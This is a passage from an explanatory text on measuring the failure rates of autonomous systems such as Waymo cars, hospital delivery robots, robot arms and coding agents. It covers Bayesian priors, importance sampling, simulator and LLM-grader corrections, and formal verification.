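| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
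| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human figure of 1.09. With one death, it would be 1.75. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference. The last row of the table makes a lower death rate plausible, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, and the human figures include far more serious injuries than deaths.

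These results depend on how Waymo built the human benchmark. Its researchers used police crash reports and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. They left out freeways, so the comparison doesn't apply to the dispute over freeway driving in California, covered in a later section. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They counted vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, because a collision between two cars counts against both drivers. Counting crashes per mile for the human benchmark would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

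The most debatable adjustment is for unreported crashes. American police never hear about an estimated 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but even without the correction, Waymo's cars would have about three quarters fewer injury crashes. A Waymo car also sometimes has nobody inside to be hurt, which could lower its injury rate. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in crashes that set them off is just as large. The data don't allow an adjustment for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

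The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The researchers had to judge from written reports which incidents a human driver would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 they examined. They could not calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

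Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The crash record would have been most useful before Waymo decided to run its cars without a driver, but every mile in it was driven after that decision. Waymo bases such decisions on a separate safety case, a structured argument that each new version is safe enough, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. The record also pools many versions of the software, so if the latest version were worse than the others, the difference would take a long time to show up in the total.

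A later buyer is in a better position than the first one. If other hospitals have already used the same model of robot, their records exist before this hospital's trials begin.

### Adding trial results to an earlier record

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine the two. The tester states a prior for the failure rate $p$, then multiplies the probability of each possible rate by how likely that rate was to produce the trial results. The usual choice of prior is a Beta distribution, because the update is then simple addition. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ and the robot fails $k$ times in $n$ trials, the updated belief, called the posterior, is

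$$p \mid \text{results} \sim \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

So $a$ works like a count of earlier failures and $b$ like a count of earlier successes. $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Starting from there, the probability that the failure rate is at most $x$ after $n$ clean deliveries is

$$1-(1-x)^{n+1}.$$

After 50 clean deliveries, there is a 93% probability that the robot fails at most 5% of the time, but only a 40% probability that it fails at most 1% of the time. These probabilities describe this particular robot, unlike a confidence level, but they are only as reliable as the prior.

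Suppose the same model has made 250 clean deliveries in another hospital. If this hospital counts them all fully, its prior is $\text{Beta}(1, 251)$, and after 48 more clean deliveries there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is at most 1%. Without the earlier record, it would need 298. If the other building has wider corridors and fewer lifts, the hospital might count each earlier delivery as half a delivery, and would then need 173. The formula does not determine how large this discount should be.

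Jiang and Yang used this kind of updating to decide whether to approve aircraft-landing software. They started from the uniform prior and required the software to land safely at least 95% of the time. After each simulated landing, they recalculated the probability that it met this requirement. They approved the software if that probability reached 95%, rejected it if the probability fell to 5%, and otherwise continued testing. Each test had a minimum of 30 landings and a maximum of 100.

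They applied the rule to 12 controllers saved at different stages of training with two learning algorithms. It rejected nine, each within 32 landings, and approved only one, which landed safely 99% of the time. The other two were still undecided after 100 landings. One of these had landed safely about 94% of the time, which gave it a 24% probability of meeting the requirement, and the other was the controller with 95.7% mentioned in the first section. More training did not always help, since one algorithm's success rate fell from 94% after 7 million training steps to 87% after 8 million.

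With a uniform prior, this rule is almost the same as the exact tests described earlier. A controller passes after 58 clean landings, or after 92 with one failure, compared with 59 and 93 for the exact tests. Checking after every landing therefore raises the chance of approving a controller that fails exactly 5% of the time to 7.8%. Jiang and Yang report that the successful controller passed after 74 landings, which matches neither 58 nor 92 and may be an average over several runs.

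Many Bayesians would reply that if the prior is right, a posterior probability of 95% means 95% no matter when the tester stopped. That is true, but the argument depends entirely on the prior being right, and few people think a landing controller is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 1%. Jiang and Yang did not check how often their rule approves bad controllers over repeated tests, and they list this as future work.

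### The worst prior that fits what is known

Nobody knows enough to specify a whole distribution. An engineer might be able to justify being 90% sure that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 deliveries. But a Beta distribution that fits this belief also specifies exactly how the other 10% is spread over higher failure rates, which the engineer never intended. When there are few or no failures, those details can determine the result.

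Suppose the 10% doubt is entirely that the robot fails once in 100 deliveries. Then 1,000 deliveries without a failure would remove almost all of it, because such a robot would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing them all. If the doubt is instead that the robot fails slightly more than once in 1,000 deliveries, much of it remains, because such a robot would still complete all 1,000 about 37% of the time.

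In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester states only the partial belief they can defend. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what form that prior takes for claims about a failure rate, including when some trials fail.

Take the engineer's belief and suppose the hospital wants to claim that the robot fails at most once in 1,000 deliveries. The robot then completes 1,000 deliveries without a failure. The worst prior for this claim follows from asking where each part of the probability would do the most damage:

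- The 90% can sit anywhere from 0 to 1 in 10,000. A clean record is least likely at the top of this range, so the worst prior puts all of it at exactly 1 in 10,000.
- The 10% has to sit above 1 in 10,000. Any of it between there and 1 in 1,000 would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Among the rates that contradict the claim, those just above 1 in 1,000 are the hardest to rule out with a clean record. The worst prior puts the full 10% there.

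A robot that fails once in 10,000 deliveries completes 1,000 without a failure with probability $0.9999^{1000} = 0.905$. For one that fails once in 1,000, the probability is $0.999^{1000} = 0.368$. The chance that the claim is true is therefore at least

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.905}{0.9 \times 0.905 + 0.1 \times 0.368} = 0.957,$$

or about 96%. Any other prior that fits the engineer's belief would give the same figure or a higher one. Reaching 95% takes only 830 clean deliveries, while the zero-failure test without a prior needs 2,995. The two 95% figures aren't equivalent, though, because only the first depends on the engineer's belief being sound.

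Zhao and colleagues repeated Kalra and Paddock's calculation in this way. If an assessor is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to conclude, with 95% probability, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the same conclusion takes 476 million miles, more than the 275 million that the standard calculation requires.

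The hospital can't use this belief to support any claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, however many clean deliveries it collects, because the belief allows the robot's rate to be exactly that. A failure also lowers the hospital's confidence far more than it would under an ordinary prior. After a failure, the worst case for the 90% shifts from 1 in 10,000 to the lowest rate anyone could believe in, because an almost perfect robot would be the least likely to fail. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest credible rate. If that rate is one in a million, a single failure in the 1,000 deliveries cuts the probability from 96% to about 2%, and the hospital would need about 7,660 deliveries in total, with no second failure, to get back to 95%. The exact test without a prior would need about 4,740.

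The worst prior also depends on the question, so an assessor has to find it again for each one. Suppose the hospital has only 100 deliveries, all without failure, and wants to know the robot's average failure rate, perhaps to estimate the number of failures in a year. The prior that was worst for the earlier claim gives 1.8 failures per 10,000 deliveries. But another prior that fits the same belief, and puts the 10% probability at a failure rate of about 1 in 100, gives 4.9. At 200 deliveries a day, that is 36 expected failures a year instead of 13. Zhao and colleagues warn that a "conservative" assumption borrowed from another calculation can give an optimistic answer.

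### Who sets the prior, and on what evidence

The conclusion about the robot now depends largely on what the engineer believed beforehand, which is an obvious objection to it. A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The engineer's initial 90% was already odds of 9 to 1, so the 830 deliveries only had to roughly double the odds. The table shows how many clean deliveries the hospital would need if the initial belief were weaker.

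| Initial confidence in at most 1 failure in 10,000 | Clean deliveries needed for a 95% probability of at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

With an initial confidence of 95%, the robot would pass with no trials. With an initial confidence below about 56%, the method needs more trials than the test without a prior. A vendor who could choose the initial confidence could therefore largely determine whether the robot passes.

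The best defence of the method is that it makes this dependence visible. Without the method, an expert's confidence still influences the decision, but nobody can see by how much. Strigini (2025) similarly argues that formal probabilistic arguments can expose a claim as outlandish and show what evidence a more modest claim would need. But seeing the dependence is little help when the evidence for the prior is thin, as it often is.

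One possible source is the vendor's record with earlier products. Suppose all $n$ of its previous robots turned out to fail at most once in 10,000 deliveries. Under the same assumption of near-ignorance that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, the probability that the next robot will also do so is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If all eight earlier robots succeeded, the formula gives a 90% chance that the new one will too. But each of the eight would need its own evidence, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 deliveries without a failure. A vendor with large fleets already at work might have that evidence, while a start-up with its first product can't. The formula also assumes that the new robot resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure such similarity for software.

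Good engineering practice is an even weaker basis for a numerical estimate of reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that hardly anyone had recorded how often systems built to the recommended standards met their targets, or how often a supposedly proven property turned out to be false. Without such records, an engineer who is 90% sure that a system meets its target because its developers followed a standard is mostly guessing.

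Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety devices that use no machine learning. A car might have a separate system that only brings it to a safe stop, which is simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. The history of similar devices, checked in similar ways, could support a high prior. In the hospital, a bumper that cuts power to the wheels on contact could justify strong confidence that the robot won't crush anyone. It wouldn't show that the robot takes medicine to the right patient, so the hospital would need a separate prior for that.

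A falling rate of interventions is more tempting evidence but less reliable. Companies that test cars with safety drivers record how often the driver takes over, and the rate usually falls as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to treat this rate as a measure of safety. First, drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong and sometimes miss real danger, and they may pay less attention as the car gets better. Second, a trend over many updates doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. The first problem would also apply to an attendant who has followed the delivery robot for months and stopped expecting trouble.

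Evidence from another place carries over only if the assessor is very sure that the new place is no harder. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it took in the first city, because the assessor had a strong belief about the car in the first city but has a much weaker belief about how the two cities compare. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software in the same city.

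For these reasons, the vendor should supply the evidence for a prior, but the hospital or an independent assessor should set the figure. They should set it before the trials begin, and should not count any delivery both in the prior and as a trial result. They can then check whether a more sceptical figure would change the decision. If the hospital can defend 75% but not 90%, it needs 2,050 clean deliveries instead of 830, which adds about six days of trials at 200 deliveries a day. For a claimed failure rate of one in a million, the same disagreement would add years of trials.

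## Finding rare failures with targeted tests, simulators and automated graders

When an agent fails too rarely for ordinary trials to reveal much, a tester can choose conditions that are likely to make it fail. The hospital could send its robot out with a nearly flat battery, or to a ward where two patients share a surname. These tests find faults quickly, but they don't show how often those faults will cause failures in practice, because the tester chose the conditions. A robot that fails all ten hand-picked deliveries might fail once a day or once a century in ordinary work.

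### Finding failures and measuring their rate

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulator. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random sensor errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared drawing these errors at random with two methods that search for errors that cause a collision. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause collisions with errors that are as likely as possible. Diffusion-based sampling generates many patterns of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30%, retrains on them and repeats.

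| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 2 cents |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 52 cents |

Only the first row gives evidence about the truck's collision rate. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 0.15% per cut-in, if the assumed sensor errors are realistic. The other two percentages measure how good the searches are at causing collisions. Adaptive stress testing caused more collisions partly because it kept repeating similar errors. Those errors were also much less likely to occur than the ones the other search found.

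Finding failures is useful even without an estimate of how often they occur. Warner and colleagues grouped the collisions into common patterns that developers can replay and try to fix. A hospital that discovers one plausible way for its robot to give medicine to the wrong patient may have enough reason to reject the robot. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows how good the search is at finding failures.

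### Weighting hard cases by how common they are

Importance sampling turns targeted tests into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester runs hard cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in use and $Q(x)$ in the test, the estimate from $n$ trials is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i, \qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

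where $c_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A situation that comes up ten times too often in the test counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a crowded lift on 2% of its deliveries, and the hospital arranges for a crowded lift in half of its 400 trials.

| | Crowded lift | Other deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real work | 2% | 98% |
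| Share of trials | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Failures in 200 trials | 20 | 0 |

The robot failed in 5% of the trials, but its estimated failure rate in use is 20 × 0.04 / 400 = 0.2%. In 400 ordinary deliveries, it would have met about eight crowded lifts and probably failed once or not at all. If it fails only in crowded lifts, an equally precise estimate would take about 26 times as many ordinary trials.

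But the hospital doesn't know that the robot never fails on other deliveries. A single failure among them would add 1.96 / 400 = 0.49 percentage points to the estimate, more than all 20 lift failures together. If the hospital bounds the two groups separately, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 2.1%. With 400 ordinary deliveries and one failure, it would be 1.2%. Targeted testing improved the estimate but loosened the bound, because half of the trials covered only 2% of the work.

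Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound that applies directly to weighted results. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the trials from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from ordinary use. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, because every situation comes up at least $1-\alpha$ times as often as it does in use. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure rate is at most

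$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. The last term makes the bound loose for small tests. For the hospital's 400 trials it gives 4.5%. At a failure rate of 0.2%, it only starts to beat the exact bound from ordinary trials at about 100,000 runs, which is practical in a simulator but not in a corridor.

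The advantage can be considerable in large tests. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a car braking behind another car. Ten times as many runs shrank the gap between their bound and the true failure rate by a factor of about ten, compared with about three for ordinary trials and the exact bound.

### When the search misses a kind of failure

Suppose the robot tips over if its load sits more than 3 standard deviations too far to the right, or more than 2 too far to the left. The true probability of tipping is 2.4%. A search finds only the right-hand failures, so the tester concentrates the trials around loads 3 standard deviations too far right. The estimate then settles near 0.135%, about one-eighteenth of the true probability.

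The tester would see no sign of this problem in the results, because a load far enough to the left would come up only about once in 3.5 million trials. Without one, the results look consistent and the calculated margin of error is small. If such a load appeared in a test of 10,000 trials, its weight would be over 36,000, and that single failure would raise the estimated probability above 360%.

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that this can happen whenever a search overlooks one of two separate failure regions like these. The estimate is far too low, but the error calculated from the data looks acceptable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly warns that, with language models, a search can produce many more failures and still give an unreliable estimate of their rate.

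Arief and colleagues address this by estimating the probability of a larger region that is sure to contain all the failures. They train a classifier to draw the region's boundary, and a poor classifier makes the result too cautious instead of too optimistic. However, this assumes that if one situation causes a failure, every more extreme situation does too. The tipping robot violates that assumption, because it goes from unsafe to safe and back to unsafe as a load moves from far left to far right.

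### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

Targeting tests at hard cases requires knowing which cases are hard, but an agent that almost never fails provides few examples. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early demonstration of targeted testing for learned agents. They trained a failure predictor on the records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. They used this method on an agent controlling a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. They also used it on an agent driving a simulated car, counting any collision with a wall as a failure.

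| Runs needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, ordinary tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. With the predictor, finding a failure took a median of 198 times fewer runs for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took only 14 and 34 times fewer runs, respectively. The reduction was smaller because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure the agent has, whereas a search can stop at the first one.

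To estimate the probability of failure, Uesato and colleagues drew starting situations at random and accepted each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A situation with 100 times the predicted risk was therefore ten times as likely to enter the test. They proved that this gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. Rating every situation as twice as risky as it is makes no difference, because the weights cancel the error. The dangerous mistake is to rate a risky situation as safe, since the test will then rarely include it.

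The method also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in 500,000 ordinary runs, so ordinary testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing.

The method depends on the weaker versions failing in much the same ways as the final one. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million ordinary runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid. A hospital that could run that many trials could measure its robot's failure rate directly and would not need the method. If training stopped the robot from bumping into beds but a late update made it misread wristbands, the records of earlier versions would lead testers to the wrong fault.

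He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied weighted testing to a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. A risk model trained on 99 earlier attempts selected difficult starting positions for 50 trials. The weighted failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%).

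The first interval is about as narrow as one from 140 ordinary trials, but it may be too narrow. He and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 50 results, which can't account for kinds of failure absent from them. They also used the same risk model to choose the training examples, to decide which of two policies controls the arm, and to select the tests. If the model misses some kind of failure, training is less likely to fix it and the tests less likely to reveal it.

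### Reusing the records of another policy

A hospital that has run one version of the robot's software for a year may want to use those records to estimate how a new version would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation. The same weighting applies, except that it corrects for the robot's choices instead of the tester's. For a delivery with $T$ decisions, the weight is

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

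the probability that the new policy would have made the recorded choices, divided by the probability that the old one made them. The weighted share of failures then estimates the new policy's failure rate without a single new delivery.

The records must include how likely the old policy was to make each choice, and the old policy must have made each choice the new one might make at least some of the time. If the old software always used the service corridor, its records contain no evidence about the main corridor.

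Long tasks make the estimate unstable because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old software turned left or right at random at each junction, while the new one turns left 90% of the time. Each left turn in the records multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each right turn by 0.2. After several junctions, a few deliveries have very large weights and the rest barely affect the estimate. The usual measure of this imbalance is the effective number of trials, $(\sum W)^2/\sum W^2$. With 20,000 recorded deliveries, it is approximately:

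| Junctions per delivery | Largest possible weight | Effective number of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 357 | 140 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 1 |

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which applies importance sampling to errors in a car's perception, points out that capping the weight of each step does not cap the product of the weights. It therefore shrinks the weights with an exponent between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but no longer right on average. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the variance of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the problem's dimension, although a well-designed test can reduce it. Records from a different policy are therefore most useful when the task involves few decisions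 or the new policy differs only slightly from the old one.

### A readiness score without an error guarantee

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a system that tests factory pick-and-place robots in simulation and combines the results into a single score. It first runs 10,000 simulated trials for each of two robot arms, spread evenly over conditions such as friction, weight and clutter. It then runs 10,000 more for one of the arms, the Franka Panda, in the conditions where that arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The aim is to map where success turns into failure. In one of the resulting models, lifting a 1 kg object successfully at least half the time requires a friction coefficient above about 0.8.

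The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials and 63.9% of the others, or 48.6% overall. Kim did not weight the trials by how common each condition is in a factory, so none of these figures is the success rate to expect there.

ROBOGATE also tests policies in 68 fixed scenarios and gives each a Confidence Score out of 100:

$$C = 100\,(0.30\,G + 0.20\,T + 0.25\,K + 0.15\,E + 0.10\,B).$$

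Here $G$ measures successful grasps, $T$ speed, $K$ the absence of collisions, $E$ success in difficult scenarios and $B$ the comparison with a baseline. Despite its name, the score has no confidence level or margin of error. The weights are fixed choices, and Kim gives no bound on how often a policy with a given score would fail.

The score can also be high for a useless policy. A version of NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.6 failed in all 68 scenarios but scored 49, because it was fast and never hit anything. A simple scripted controller that succeeded every time scored 76.

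GR00T would not pass ROBOGATE's actual test, which requires a policy to meet separate limits for grasping, speed, collisions, drops and missed grasps. But these limits apply to observed results. A policy could fail 5 of the 68 scenarios and still reach the required 92% success rate. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of factory work, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 15%.

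The same version of GR00T had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in another simulator. Kim attributes the difference to the two simulators' graphics, physics and objects, and argues that the test setup was sound because the scripted controller always succeeded. But a fault in the shared code that converts the learned models' outputs into movements could also explain why all seven failed every scenario, even the easy ones. Whatever the cause, a result from one simulator is weak evidence of performance elsewhere until someone compares it with real trials.

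### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements, uses such a comparison directly. The tester runs a small number of tasks both in reality and in the simulator, and measures the average gap between the two results. Adding this gap to the simulator's average over many more tasks gives the estimate

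$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s'_i),$$

where $s_j$ are the results of the $N$ extra simulated tasks, and $y_i$ and $s'_i$ are the real and simulated results of the $n$ paired tasks.

Suppose the delivery robot fails in 3% of 2,000 simulated deliveries. It also fails in six of 60 real deliveries (10%) and in three simulations of the same 60 (5%). The average gap is 5 percentage points, and adding it to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as both sets of tasks come from the robot's conditions of use.

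A poor simulator still makes the estimate less precise. If real and simulated results both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They used a robot arm handling about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success, and calculated 90% confidence intervals from 60 paired trials plus hundreds or thousands of simulated ones. The table shows how many real trials the simulator saved for a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and for a general-purpose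 policy called π0.

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would have helped little, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the gap. In the last row, π0 nearly always did well, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences.

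The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the extra objects from public libraries and removed those with no real counterpart. If the simulator's accuracy differs between the library objects and the toys, the correction will be slightly wrong.

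The method saves little when failures are very rare. If all 60 real deliveries succeed, the robot could still fail in up to 4.9% of deliveries where the simulator predicts success. Showing that such failures occur in at most 1% of deliveries takes 299 real deliveries, as many as a test without a simulator. The same problem limits the correction from the section on fixed numbers of trials, which adds an assumed gap $\alpha$ to a bound from simulation. Without other evidence that the simulator is accurate, justifying a small $\alpha$ takes about as many real trials as the simulator was meant to save.

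### Correcting automated graders

Developers of software agents often have too many results for people to check, so they use a language model to grade them. The same method can correct for the grader's mistakes, with the grader in place of the simulator and a person's careful check in place of the real trial.

Suppose an automated grader marks 5% of an agent's 5,000 refunds as failures. A person checks another 200 refunds, chosen at random, and finds 14 failures (7%). The grader marks eight of those 200 as failures (4%), seven correctly and one wrongly. Its failure rate on this sample is 3 percentage points too low, so adding 3 points to the original 5% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 320 human checks with no grader.

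The grader agreed with the person on 96% of the refunds, but because failures are rare, a grader can miss half of them and still agree with people almost all the time. Without the correction, the 5,000 grades would give a 95% interval for the failure rate of 4.4% to 5.6%, which is narrow but wrong if the true rate is near 8%. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, warn that labels from language models can cause substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals even when most of the labels are right.

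The person has to check a random sample, including refunds the grader passed. Checking only refunds the grader marked as failures would reveal its false alarms but none of the failures it missed. A new version of the agent probably needs a new sample, because it may make mistakes the grader is worse at detecting.

### Evaluation without known answers

Sometimes no person can supply the right answer either. If an agent changes a website to increase the time people spend on it, nobody can observe the change's true average effect on all users, and an experiment gives only a noisy estimate. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work here because it needs at least a few correct labels.

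Cho and colleagues replace the labels with e-values, which the section on sequential tests describes as the winnings in a fair bet. After each decision, one bettor bets against the claim that it was correct, and another bets against the claim that it was wrong. To find a range for the number of correct decisions, the method goes through every combination of correct and wrong decisions. It rules out a combination if the bets against it have turned $1 into at least $10, which happens to the true combination at most 10% of the time. The 90% confidence range runs from the smallest to the largest number of correct decisions among the remaining combinations.

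The bets must account for how an agent reacts to earlier results. In one example, an agent makes a good change, a test wrongly suggests the change did harm, and the agent responds with a bad fix. The range misses the true value 14.5% of the time, above the permitted 10%, if each combination has its own betting strategy, and 4.5% of the time if all combinations share one.

They tried the method on two coding agents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The researchers timed the code before and after each change on 10 to 150 test networks that the agents had not seen, stopping when the evidence was clear. By their estimates, at least 15% of Opus's changes made the code at least 5% faster, compared with at most 11% of Haiku's. These figures are weaker than confidence bounds because they are valid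 only on average over repeated studies. However, the 90% confidence ranges show that some of each agent's changes sped up the code by at least 10%.

The method uses repeated measurements instead of known answers, so it suits decisions whose effects show up in data. A hospital could use it to judge an agent that keeps adjusting the delivery schedule to shorten waiting times. It would not help judge whether the robot gave a box of medicine to the right patient, because that delivery happens only once and someone has to check it.

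## Formal proofs and what they guarantee about failure

Formal verification means proving that every behaviour of a mathematical model meets a written requirement, for example that a robot never drives into a stationary obstacle. This can support a stronger claim than the statistical bounds in earlier sections, which allow for some failures and some chance of error. If the proof is correct, the model can't break the requirement even in a one-in-a-billion case, so the claim needs no confidence level. But the proof covers only the model, and the real robot may still break the requirement if it behaves in ways the model leaves out.

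### Model checking

A model checker is a program that goes through every state a finite model can reach and tests whether a requirement holds. In probabilistic model checking, each move between states has a probability, and the program calculates the probability of an outcome such as a successful delivery.

Suppose the robot has to pass through a door. The model has three states: at the door, through it, and failed. On each attempt, the robot gets through with probability 0.95, stays at the door to try again with probability 0.04, and fails with probability 0.01. Let $f$ be the probability that it eventually fails. It either fails on this attempt or ends up back where it started, so

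$$f = 0.01 + 0.04f, \qquad f = \frac{0.01}{0.96} \approx 1.04\%.$$

For a larger model, the program solves a system of such equations, one for each state.

The calculation is exact, but the probabilities in it are usually estimated from trials. If the hospital saw 95 passes, four retries and one failure in 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound on $f$ would be 4.8%.

*QANAD* (2024) applies probabilistic model checking to hospital robots that deliver medicine. Urgent deliveries must succeed with probability 99.9%, but doors along the way may be closed, so one plan sends two robots with the same medicine by different routes. If each robot failed 1.04% of the time, independently of the other, both would fail on about one delivery in 9,200, which easily meets the requirement. But if someone closes the doors on both routes on one delivery in 200, the plan fails at least 0.5% of the time and does not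 meet the requirement. A model that treats the doors as independent would not account for this.

Large models are hard to check because each added variable multiplies the number of states. A model with 100 positions, 100 battery levels and 20 doors that can each be open or closed has about 10 billion states, and each additional door doubles that number. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016), which models a household robot, describes this "state space explosion" as the main drawback of model checking.

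### Reachability analysis for neural-network controllers

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list its states one by one. Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead. It begins with the set of permitted starting states, calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, and repeats this for each following step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the robot is safe for all the steps calculated.

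Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the calculated ones are larger than they need to be. Suppose a robot is 2 to 4 metres from a wall, and each second its controller moves it half of the remaining distance. After one second it will be 1 to 2 metres away. A crude method records only that the distance is between 2 and 4 metres and the movement between 1 and 2. It has to allow for the shortest distance combined with the longest movement, so it puts the robot 0 to 3 metres from the wall and can't rule out a collision, even though the robot is safe. Splitting the starting distances into two ranges, 2 to 3 metres and 3 to 4, narrows the result to between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, which rules out a collision.

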